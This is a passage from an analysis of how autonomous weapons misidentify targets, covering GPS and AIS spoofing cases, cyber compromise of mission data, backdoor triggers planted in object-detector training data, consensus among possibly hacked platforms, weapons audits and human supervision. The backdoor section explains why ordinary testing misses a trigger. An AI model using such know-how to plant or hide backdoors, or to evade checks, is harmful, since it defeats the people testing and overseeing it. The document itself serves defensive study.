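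Sensors can also fail together without an adversary. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser ranging killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues use the official investigation to show that a simple majority vote between sensors is unsafe, because two of the three sensor systems had failed to recognise her correctly. The software changed its classification at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the same track for an object even when its label changes. In a weapon, a label that keeps changing would also be a good reason not to fire.

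### Looking for signs of tampering

Anomaly detection looks for inputs that seem unlike anything in normal use. It can search for the patch itself, compare successive video frames, or check whether the label stays the same when the software enlarges or shrinks the picture. Zhang and colleagues preferred the resizing check because the patches they tested worked only within a narrow range of sizes.

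A detector can still miss an object after a defence program has found and covered the patch on it. Wang and colleagues tested a leading program that looks for suspicious areas and covers them. In one scene with two patched cars, the program missed one patch, perhaps because the attackers had made the pattern smooth enough to pass for an ordinary surface. It covered the other patch, but the detector still failed to find that car.

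Checks for patches also raise false alarms. For example, if 10 of 1,000 enemy vehicles in an area carry a patch, a check that flags 90 per cent of patched vehicles and 5 per cent of ordinary ones will flag 9 patched vehicles and about 50 ordinary ones. Many of those 50 may only be muddy, damaged or loaded with equipment. If the weapon holds fire whenever a vehicle is flagged, it loses about 5 per cent of the ordinary targets it would otherwise have attacked.

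The benefit of holding fire after an alarm depends on the attacker's aim. It protects a civilian truck that someone has made look like a tank, but it makes no difference if someone has hidden a tank, because the drone would not have attacked it anyway. The alarm helps against hiding only if the drone can report it to a person or check again with another sensor, and a cheap drone without a data link may be able to do neither.

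## False positions and false tracks

A weapon can recognise every vehicle correctly and still attack its own side if it has the wrong position for itself or for one of them. Weapons can use position as evidence of allegiance because a tank behind enemy lines is probably an enemy tank, and an aircraft flying home along an agreed corridor at the expected time is probably friendly. Many friendly platforms also report their positions, so a weapon can compare each tank it detects with a list of where friendly tanks should be.

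The weapon's own position data may be wrong. It calculates a target's coordinates by adding the target's distance and direction to its own position, so any error in that position shifts the coordinates of everything it detects by the same amount. The weapon may instead have a false position for something else. If spoofed signals cause a friendly tank to report a position 2 km from its true one, a drone that detects the tank will find no friendly vehicle listed where the tank actually is and may class it as hostile, even though nobody has interfered with the drone.

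### A permitted square in the wrong place

Suppose a drone may attack any military vehicle inside a 5 km by 5 km square just west of friendly lines, which commanders chose because only enemy vehicles are in it. False navigation signals then make the drone calculate that it is 2 km west of its true position. When it calculates that it has reached the square's eastern edge, it is really 2 km past that edge. It therefore searches a square of the same size, shifted 2 km to the east.

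The two squares overlap in a strip 3 km by 5 km, or 15 km² out of 25. The other 10 km² that the drone searches, 40 per cent of the total, lies outside the permitted square. For a square with sides of length L, and a shift of a in one direction and b at right angles to it (neither larger than L), the rule is:

share of searched ground outside the square = 1 − (1 − a/L) × (1 − b/L)

If a false position shifts a square search area 5 km on each side by 2 km along its diagonal, 49 per cent of the ground searched lies outside the intended area. A 2 km shift parallel to one side puts 40 per cent, or 10 km², outside. With a square 20 km on each side, the same parallel shift puts only 10 per cent outside, but that is 40 km², four times as much ground.

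If 20 enemy vehicles are spread evenly across the permitted square and 18 friendly ones are in the strip to its east, the drone still covers 12 of the enemy vehicles. It therefore finds 30 vehicles, 60 per cent of them friendly. Its recogniser correctly labels all 30 as military vehicles, but the drone classes the 18 friendly ones as enemies because it judges allegiance only by whether a vehicle appears to be inside the square. The prior odds were wrong for the area the drone actually searched, though they were right for the area the commanders had in mind. A 2 km safety margin inside every edge would prevent this, but would leave only 1 km² to search.

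### Experiments on a drone and a yacht

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Civil GPS signals are not encrypted or authenticated, and their format is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them.

In June 2012 a University of Texas team spoofed its own small drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone hovered about 60 feet up while the team broadcast counterfeit signals from a hilltop 620 metres away (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). The signals made the drone's receiver report false movement, and the autopilot corrected for it by moving the drone the opposite way. In the last three demonstrations the receiver reported a climb, so the drone dropped towards the ground.

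The drone was using civil GPS at short range, and a safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control. According to Shepard and colleagues, crashing a drone this way is not difficult, but steering it precisely is hard. The attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. An adversary trying to shift a weapon's search area needs less precision, since a position error of a kilometre or two in roughly the right direction would be enough.

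A year later the team spoofed a ship with a human crew. The yacht White Rose of Drachs was about 30 miles off Italy, sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a superyacht at sea* (2013). The false signals made the yacht appear to be drifting sideways, as if in a current, and the captain steered to compensate. Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the captain kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned route while the yacht itself moved about 700 metres away from it.

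The team also tested a way to detect the deception by comparing the GPS position with one calculated from the ship's compass and speed. It missed the first, slow stage of the attack. During a faster stage, it raised the alarm in time in four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the checks. The yacht's speed sensor was broken, so the team assumed a constant speed, but their calculations for ships in general gave similar results. A slow enough attack would carry a ship 400 metres off course undetected more than 90 per cent of the time, while an error of 7 km would almost always be detected. The 2 km in the example above falls between those figures, though a drone flying through wind would have different limits from a ship in a current.

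### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone with little visible damage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gave the best-known explanation. An anonymous engineer, who said he was working on the captured aircraft, claimed that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications so that it switched to autopilot, then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran, at a point it had calculated to be its home base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres.

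US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Independent specialists also had doubts. Shepard and colleagues called the claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to fake. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) objected that the drone's lost-link procedure did not include landing by itself at its home base.

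Some experts speculated that Iran had jammed the military signals and that the drone had then fallen back on civil ones. This could answer the first objection, but nobody has shown that the drone was programmed to switch to civil signals. The US officials could not say at the time how Iran had obtained the aircraft intact, and the incident is weak evidence of how Iran did it. Even if the engineer's account is correct, the RQ-170 landed in the wrong country but did not misidentify a target.

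### Drones diverted from the war in Ukraine

The reports from the Baltic states in 2026 are stronger. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones meant for targets in Russia hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, 40 km from the Russian border. The tanks were empty and nobody was injured, but Latvia's defence minister had to resign (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had deliberately used electronic warfare to divert the drones.

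Later that month Lithuania accused Russia of using false GPS signals to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace. It counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 km (Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*). On 11 November officials said at least four drones had strayed into Baltic airspace overnight during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

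Höller considers Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia diverts drones on purpose, but it comes from the government whose drones hit a friendly country. Lithuania's count is evidence that Russia can spoof receivers across the region, but a drone whose navigation is only jammed may also drift over a border. Russia likely pushed some of these drones off course, but whether it chose where they ended up is much less certain.

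These reports do not say that the drones selected their own targets. If one had carried software to recognise oil tanks, the software would have correctly matched the tanks in Rēzekne, even though they were in the wrong country. The drones were also hard for Latvia's defenders to identify because they came from Russian airspace. A rule that treated everything arriving from Russia as Russian would have misidentified them. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another drone, probably Ukrainian, over Estonia. The pilot may well have been right to do so, because a friendly drone with a warhead and a false position is dangerous to anyone underneath it.

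Interference has a different effect on drones that can choose targets. On 2 December, Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser and the radio specialist who examined the V2U, said that electronic warfare over Kyiv had forced Russian drones to select targets with their onboard systems (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). Drones knocked off their intended target now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, 2026). This is one official's account, and it concerns a city that Russia was attacking anyway, but it suggests that disrupting such a drone's navigation may move the explosion to another street rather than prevent it.

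### Warships in places they never went

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course over the automatic identification system (AIS), which was designed to prevent collisions. Aircraft broadcast similar information over ADS-B. Neither system was built to verify messages, so a weapon or command post that relies on either can form a false track.

In February 2021 nine Swedish warships appeared on public tracking sites as if on manoeuvres in the Baltic, and the Swedish Navy said the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts found a pattern unique to the false position messages and searched a worldwide archive for it. They found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European. The analysts confirmed 15 cases with satellite images, which showed open water at each ship's reported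 position. When the same ships were broadcasting normal tracks, the images showed them at their reported positions every time.

On 18 and 19 June 2021, a false AIS track showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odesa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The ship was docked in Odesa, in view of a live webcam. A few days later it did sail past Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. Global Fishing Watch warns that a false track could serve as a pretext for attacking a ship.

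Nobody has established who made the tracks. According to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *AIS Spoofing in Contested Waters* (2021), Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas experiments, said the tracks fitted a pattern of Russian disinformation but that he could not be sure. Nor is it clear whether anyone transmitted false messages by radio. Some of the shore stations that supposedly received them were too far away to have done so, and somebody may have added the tracks directly to the data. In that case, a nearby ship would have noticed nothing, while staff at a distant headquarters using the database would have seen a destroyer in the wrong place. There is no public evidence that a weapon ever acted on one of these tracks.

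### Route and timing at Tower 22

Defenders can also infer an object's identity from its route and arrival time. The January 2024 attack on Tower 22, which killed three American soldiers, seemed at first to show how this can go wrong. A day after the attack, Baldor and Madhani cited two anonymous officials who said that defenders may have mistaken the enemy drone for a returning American one, and who gave this as the reason nobody had tried to shoot it down.

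The Army's later investigation did not confirm this. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, but the Army withheld over half of its more than 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the crew in the operations centre were watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept their attention and their surveillance camera on the American drone as it landed. The explosion came at 5:35. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft".

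The crew said they had not seen the drone on their screens, though they remembered two objects that they had taken for birds or judged too distant to matter. So the published findings describe a track that nobody properly assessed, rather than an enemy drone that somebody labelled friendly. The base also had no weapon for shooting down drones, which is another reason nobody tried. It had only electronic warfare equipment, and the Army had turned down its request for something better four months earlier. On present evidence, Tower 22 is a case of distraction, exhaustion and poor training, though the withheld pages might change this picture.

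The Washington Post reports that the militants may still have used the friendly landing, expecting it to limit the base's view and timing their attack to match. An autonomous defence that cleared aircraft by route and timing would have a similar weakness. Suppose that 90 per cent of returning drones arrive on the expected route at the expected time, and that 2 per cent of enemy drones do so by chance. A match then multiplies the odds that a drone is friendly by 45. If the enemy has watched enough landings to match the pattern 60 per cent of the time, a match multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Counting aircraft would help, because when the base expects one drone and the radar shows two objects, the schedule can account for only one of them.

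### Authenticated navigation signals

Military GPS signals are encrypted and unpredictable, which makes them hard to imitate. A drone loses this protection if it switches to civilian signals when the military ones disappear, as some experts suspected the RQ-170 did. Cheap drones with civilian receivers lack this protection from the start.

Satellite operators can add a digital signature to civil signals so that receivers can check where the data came from. Shepard and colleagues called for this in 2012, when the American proposals had no dedicated funding and would have authenticated each satellite's signal only once every five minutes. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than 8 km in that time, enough to cross the permitted square. Europe's Galileo system began offering signed navigation data to civilian users in 2025.

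A valid signature proves who created the data, but the receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time. An adversary can therefore falsify the distance by delaying a genuine signal, as with relayed IFF replies. Receivers can guard against this by also checking direction, because real signals come from satellites all over the sky, while false signals from a single transmitter all come from one place. Bhatti and Humphreys favoured a two-antenna version of this check for ships, but noted that its size and cost are more of a problem for small drones.

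### Inertial and visual cross-checks

An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to estimate how far the drone has travelled. Radio signals cannot interfere with those measurements, but small errors build up quickly. A constant error of b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after time t. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, makes the estimated position wrong by 1.8 km after ten minutes and 7.2 km after twenty. Better units drift far less but cost more.

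The inertial estimate can therefore expose a sudden jump in the satellite position but is poor at exposing a slow drift. The detector on the yacht had the same weakness. Many drones also use satellite data to correct the inertial estimate, which weakens the check further because a false signal gradually corrupts the estimate too. The 2012 test drone had a partial version of this problem. It took its height from an altimeter instead of GPS, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS, which let the spoofers force it down.

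Comparing the ground with stored pictures avoids both problems, since a false radio signal doesn't change how the ground looks. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that these drones can now navigate this way. Visual navigation works badly in fog or over open water, and shelling can change the landscape until it no longer matches the pictures. Ships can make a similar check by matching radar echoes to the charted coastline. Bhatti and Humphreys thought this would help considerably against spoofing, but many crews don't trust it because the match is often poor even in normal conditions.

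Visual navigation would help keep an autonomous weapon inside its permitted square and make it harder for the people under attack to divert the weapon. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington says that "any advantage you get is temporary".

Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when its position sources conflict. Holding fire is the cautious choice, but it lets an enemy disarm the weapon by making the sources conflict. An enemy can also exploit a weapon that flies back. Some Russian drones return to the last place where they had a stable signal, and a Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit uses this to keep them circling until they run out of fuel.

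### Tests of whether a track is possible

Software can reject a track that no real object could have followed. One of the false AIS tracks showed the American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen entering the Baltic on 23 September 2020, but a message that the analysts believed was genuine placed it off Virginia on 27 September. The sea route is roughly 7,000 km, so the ship would have had to average more than 70 km/h for four days, which is far too fast for a survey vessel.

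Software can detect careless fakes by checking for impossible speeds. If a truck's reported position moves 2 km in ten seconds, its apparent speed is 720 km/h and the software can discard the report. Spread over an hour, the same 2 km changes the truck's apparent speed by at most 2 km/h, so the false position passes the test. Many of the false warship tracks showed similarly plausible movement, and whoever made them had mostly placed them where navies normally use AIS. Analysts found them through the peculiar pattern in the messages, and for the confirmed cases satellite images provided independent evidence that the ships were not there.

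Humphreys suggested adding a digital signature to each AIS message. That would stop outsiders from faking a warship's messages, but a ship with a spoofed receiver would still sign a false position, and so would a hacked platform.

A failed test is not evidence of hostility either. When a friendly truck drives out of range of a spoofing transmitter, its receiver recovers and its reported position may instantly jump 2 km. The software classifies this as an impossible track, although the latest position is correct. A weapon that treats every impossible track as hostile would attack the truck just as it starts reporting its true position again.

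## Cyber compromise of weapons and of the platforms that inform them

Cyber compromise puts an adversary inside the weapon or a friendly system, where many defences against false signals no longer help. An adversary who fakes a signal, by contrast, works from outside the weapon and needs a receiver to accept it.

### Where an intruder could change the result

The drone hunting tanks relies on data that people prepared months earlier as well as on what its sensors record in flight. An intruder could interfere at several points:

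| Data | What an intruder could change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Pictures or their labels | The model learns to miss some tanks, or to label some trucks as tanks |
| Deployed model | The learned weights, or the whole file | The same errors, without any need to reach the training pictures |
| Target library, which says how to treat each recognised type | The entry for one type | The drone classes a type of vehicle that friends drive as hostile, or spares an enemy type |
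| Mission file | The permitted area, the time window or the score threshold | The drone attacks in the wrong place or on weaker evidence |
| Sensor feed | Images on their way from the camera to the model | The drone misses a real tank or detects one that does not exist |
| Network messages | Tracks and friendly positions from other platforms | The drone takes a friend for an enemy, or an enemy for a friend |

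An intruder can change the target library or the mission file without altering the recogniser. If the intruder marks the T-72 as hostile in a sector where allied crews drive T-72s, the model will still identify every tank correctly, so testing its accuracy will not expose the change. If the intruder moves the permitted square 2 km east in the mission file, the drone will fly over the same friendly vehicles as it did under false navigation signals in the earlier example. This time its position reading is correct, so checking that reading against an inertial unit or a picture of the ground will not expose the change either.

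An intruder with access to the sensor feed could alter an image after the camera has recorded it, which would avoid most of the difficulties that limit printed patterns. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) consider such access improbable because armed forces strictly secure their data and imaging equipment. American audits of weapon security give less reason for confidence in that protection.

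A component's supplier may also keep some influence over it, which became an issue in 2026 when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An appeals court accepted that argument two to one on 25 September, although a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to The Next Web and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

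### Hidden triggers in the training data

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. A crude version might make the model miss every tank, but Liezenga and colleagues point out that developers would notice this during testing. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the image. The model learns the trigger the same way it learns turrets and tracks. If a certain marking appears often enough in training images labeled "truck", it becomes strong evidence for "truck", even on a tank.

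*BadDet+* (2026) describes the two main kinds of backdoor in object detectors. One makes the detector give any object with the trigger a label that the attacker has chosen. This could in principle make it label an ambulance as a tank, though somebody would still have to put the trigger on the ambulance. The other makes the detector stop reporting objects with the trigger, so an enemy could use it to hide its own tanks. Whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger in advance that is easy to paint and easy to see from a drone, instead of having to search for a pattern that works, as designers of printed patterns do.

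Ordinary testing measures an average:

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with the trigger

Here q is the share of test pictures that contain the trigger. Since the testers do not know about the trigger, q is normally zero and the second term disappears. A backdoored detector "behaving normally on clean data" (*DETOUR*, 2026) then scores as well as a sound one. A few stray triggers would barely change the score. If a model recognises 95 per cent of ordinary tanks and 5 per cent of those with the trigger, and one test picture in 1,000 contains it, the measured accuracy is 94.91 per cent instead of 95. Testing on ten times as many pictures of the same kind would not help, because the testers need pictures with the trigger and do not know what it is.

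It is less clear how easily an adversary could do this. Liezenga and colleagues collected a small set of pictures of military and civilian vehicles and poisoned part of it with a visible patch. The attack could succeed, but only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, so they questioned its practical use. *BadDet+* likewise finds that earlier attacks on detectors had limited practical effect, though it presents a version that works better in realistic conditions. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that most research has concerned the simpler task of labelling a whole image, and that an early attack on individual objects had a low success rate.

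An adversary might not have to break into an army's computers to poison that much data. Military developers increasingly start from public pictures and ready-made models, because building everything themselves is slow and sometimes impossible. Nobody checks all of those pictures by hand. Military collections can also be small, so a few hundred pictures may make up a substantial portion of one.

Liezenga and colleagues found existing ways of detecting poisoned pictures inadequate and built their own, which outperformed the methods they compared it with. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, so a slice of the picture with a large error may contain a patch. But the method depends on the patch standing out, and a trigger that resembled ordinary paint or equipment would probably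 be harder to find. It also requires the training pictures, which an army may never receive if it buys a finished model.

### Hacked friendly platforms

Friendly platforms can use a secret key to produce a signature for each message, which the receiver can check against the sender and the text. This stops an outsider from inventing a report or altering one on the way. However, a signature does not show that a report is true. If an intruder controls a radar's computer, the radar will sign false tracks with its genuine key. The same problem arises if the enemy seizes a platform with its network access intact.

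Suppose a friendly radar labels 90 per cent of enemy vehicles hostile, but also 1 per cent of friendly ones. Its "hostile" label has a likelihood ratio of 90. In an area where one vehicle in five is an enemy, the label raises the odds that a vehicle is an enemy from 1 to 4 to about 22 to 1, enough for an attack under the earlier threshold of 10 to 1. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an intruder controls the radar and reverses every label, the chance of a friendly vehicle being labelled hostile rises to about 6 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 15, and the label raises the odds to only 3.6 to 1. The drone should then hold fire, but it would attack if it treated a valid signature as proof.

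Commanders cannot calculate the exact chance of a hidden intrusion, but a weapon can require independent evidence before it acts on another platform's label. That evidence must help show which side the target belongs to. A drone's camera may confirm that the radar has found a tank without showing whose it is, whereas a separate sensor that tracked the tank as it left friendly lines could show that an enemy label is false.

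Relayed messages should also keep the radar's original signature, so that the drone does not count a command post's copy as a second report.

### Outvoting a hacked platform

Platforms that compare messages might be able to outvote one that sends false information. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how many members this takes in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their story, generals camped around a city have to agree on a plan, but some are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. A solution must make all the loyal generals follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

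Three members cannot reliably agree on whether a target is hostile if one of them may lie. Suppose a command post tells drone A that a vehicle is hostile, and drone B tells A that the post called it friendly. A cannot tell whether the post told the drones different things or B is lying, because it receives the same messages in both cases. Since the post may be honest, A has to accept "hostile". If the post lied and told B "friendly", B has to accept that for the same reason, and the two honest drones reach opposite conclusions.

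A fourth member solves the problem. Three drones share the messages they received from the command post, and each follows the majority. If one drone relays a false report, each of the other two still has two true reports against one false one. If the command post sends false messages, all three drones relay them accurately, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result. In general, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them send false messages, or four members for one such sender, seven for two and ten for three.

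Signatures help because drone B can no longer invent a message from the command post. If the post signs "hostile" for A and "friendly" for B, the drones can show each other the contradiction and fall back on an agreed rule, such as holding fire. The honest members can then agree no matter how many others lie, provided that messages between them arrive within a known time. Jamming can delay messages beyond that time. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that when the maximum message delay is unknown, agreement despite f liars takes at least 3f + 1 members, even with signatures.

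Platforms can agree on a false answer. If a hacked radar signs one false track and sends the same copy to everybody, the uncompromised platforms will all agree on it. The bound also assumes that no more than f members are compromised. If ten radars run the same software and an intruder finds a flaw in it, all ten may send false tracks together.

The same applies to systems that combine sensors by majority vote. If three recognisers each mistake 5 per cent of trucks for tanks, and their errors are independent, the majority will mistake about 0.7 per cent. If all three were trained on the same poisoned images and fail on the same trucks, the majority will mistake 5 per cent, the same as one recogniser alone.

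### Lost contact, long deployments and opaque models

Crewed weapons also contain software that an intruder can alter. But in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard identified several problems that are specific to autonomous weapons or especially serious in them.

Operators who have lost contact with a weapon cannot tell whether it is still working correctly. If an intruder changed its target list before launch, the change could go unnoticed until the attack, and perhaps afterwards.

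Long deployments give an adversary more time to find a way in. If the chance of success is 1 per cent each day, it is about 60 per cent over 90 days. Vignard cites Heartbleed, a flaw that went unreported for nearly two and a half years in many of the world's computers, and asks whether operators could repair a weapon remotely, recall it or make it shut down safely. All three normally need a communications link, which is another possible way in. A small attack drone that flies for half an hour is much less exposed in the air, though an intruder can still reach it in storage or through an update.

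The opacity of neural networks makes a compromise harder to recognise. Engineers can often trace a fault in conventional software to a particular instruction, but a neural network's output depends on a great many weights learned in training. Research since 2017 has not removed this problem. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) still describes the models in such weapons as partly opaque and their failures as difficult to detect.

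Vignard adds that operators may stop treating odd behaviour as a warning. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, experts called one of its moves "non-human", but it was a good move. People who have learned to expect clever surprises from a machine are less likely to suspect tampering when it behaves oddly. After a friendly-fire attack, an army might have to ground every weapon of the type involved until investigators found the cause.

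Vignard's evidence comes from conventional weapons, civilian software and stock-market crashes. The argument about lost contact hardly needs a field test, but the best public evidence on how often an adversary would succeed in practice comes from audits of American weapons, few of which select their own targets.

### Audits of American weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its first report on the cybersecurity of weapons, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), after what it called a late start by the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), testers had routinely found flaws that threatened the mission in most systems under development between 2012 and 2017, yet officials often believed their weapons were secure. Officials at one agency could list their security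 controls but had no test results showing that they worked. The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* quotes GAO's warning that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity.

The follow-up by GAO (2021) found that testing had increased, but the Pentagon was still awarding some contracts without cybersecurity requirements, and contractors only have to deliver what their contracts specify.

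DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, uses red teams, military hackers who play the enemy. In fiscal 2018 the teams found it harder to get into networks and stay there, but DOT&E estimated that defences were not improving faster than adversaries were. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio had critically disrupted missions.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 6 of 12 systems survivable, 2 partly survivable and 4 not survivable. Survivability covers missiles and other threats as well as hacking, but the shortfalls came mainly from cyber weaknesses. Only 30 per cent of systems were rated survivable over the previous nine years, but with 12 systems, a result at least this good would occur by chance about one time in eight even if nothing had improved.

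Red teams again found it harder to gain and keep access. DOT&E also says they need more resources, which may explain some of the difficulty. Some tests could not cover certain networks or subsystems. The assessments found that connections between systems magnify the risk from a local flaw. A hacked radar that feeds many weapons poses this danger. The assessments also found gaps in how ships and commands report cyber incidents. These gaps matter because other platforms will keep accepting a hacked radar's tracks until somebody reports the intrusion.

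Testing of AI is less developed. DOT&E warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies, including AI and cyber warfare (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). A year later, it was still working with the armed services and universities on methods for attacking and assessing AI systems. Legis1, citing GAO, reports that staff cuts have limited DOT&E's capacity to oversee 173 weapon programmes.

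GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes had completed cybersecurity assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Among faster-track programmes, which are meant to take no more than five years, 4 of 19 had done the assessments in time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Several others planned to test later, when flaws are harder to fix.

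DOT&E gives network owners the detailed results of its assessments in classified form, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws would let an intruder change a track or a target list. The audits support the narrower conclusion that capable testers have often got into expensive weapons whose owners thought them secure. Cheap drones may well be worse protected, as the unencrypted software on the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests.

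### Protecting software, platforms and networks

A weapon can refuse to run software that lacks the developer's signature, which makes it much harder for an intruder to replace the model in the field. This protection fails if the intruder reaches the developer first. Hackers broke into the American company SolarWinds, which then sent its customers correctly signed updates containing a backdoor. Investigators exposed the breach in December 2020. A model trained on poisoned images will also get a valid signature. The mission file and target library need signatures too, since an intruder could otherwise change them without altering the program that reads them.

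An integrity check compares the software on a platform with a trusted record. The platform can run the check when it starts, and special hardware can let it prove to other systems which software it has loaded. A drone could then require this proof from a radar before accepting its tracks, which is a more direct defence against a hacked platform than a signature on each message. But the check may miss an intruder who changes data in memory afterwards or feeds false echoes to unaltered software. A friendly radar can also fail the check halfway through a legitimate update, leaving the drone with less information about where friendly forces are.

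Separating networks limits how far an intruder can spread. A targeting computer with no connection to the internet or to office systems is harder to reach, but somebody still has to load maps, updates and mission files. Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably reached the plant's isolated network on a portable drive. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E sponsored nine attempts to physically enter military sites, and at several of them the teams found weaknesses that gave them a way into computer systems. Separation also delays genuine information, such as a warning that a friendly unit has moved.

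Because separation can fail, the Pentagon is adopting "zero trust", a set of principles that require every user and device to prove its identity and permissions even inside the network. Zero trust assumes that adversaries have already broken in, and DOT&E said in fiscal 2022 that years of assessments had confirmed this. Most of the weapon programmes that GAO reviewed in 2026 had no zero-trust strategy. Some said this was because they had no network connection, but a weapon that flies without a data link still receives software and target lists on the ground. Zero trust also would not expose a hacked radar that has the right identity and permission to send tracks.

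Using varied software reduces the chance that one flaw will compromise every platform. Vignard notes that different suppliers' systems may interact in ways nobody foresaw, and that testing all the combinations is slow and expensive. Separately written software can also share flaws. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Recognition models from two companies may have even more in common if both started from the same public model, since any backdoor in that model could survive in each of them.

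## When a human supervisor can catch the error

Human supervisors are useful because they often make different mistakes from recognition models. Two models may contain the same backdoor, but a person looking at the same vehicle will not react to the backdoor's trigger. This advantage mostly disappears if the supervisor's only information comes from the system the adversary has corrupted.

### Four conditions for a useful check

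Suppose the drone above the road reports an enemy tank and asks for permission to attack. A supervisor can catch a wrong classification only under four conditions:

- Independent evidence. A radio call from the unit that owns the tank would count. A bigger display of the drone's own result would not.
- Enough time to look at that evidence and think about it.
- Enough knowledge to doubt the machine, including which objects it tends to confuse and whether any of its equipment is faulty today.
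- A working means to stop the attack. If the weapon needs approval, the supervisor can simply withhold it. A veto works only if the order reaches the weapon.

The other three conditions help little without independent evidence. A supervisor who had an hour to study a forged track, good reason to be suspicious and a reliable abort button could still find nothing wrong with it. Under preset limits, nobody checks individual targets after launch, so a person can apply these conditions only to the choice of area, time and target types.

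A simple formula gives the errors that remain after supervision:

share of cases that end in error = machine's error rate × (1 − share of errors the supervisor catches)

Suppose the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of them leaves 5 wrong decisions. If the same supervisor, with the same training, sees only the corrupted feed, they might catch 10 per cent, which leaves 45.

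Deception will probably also make the machine err more often. If the machine's error rate rises to 20 per cent and the supervisor catches only 10 per cent of those errors, 180 of every 1,000 cases end in error. An army that tested its software and its supervisors separately in peacetime, then multiplied the results, would have expected 5 errors per 1,000 cases.

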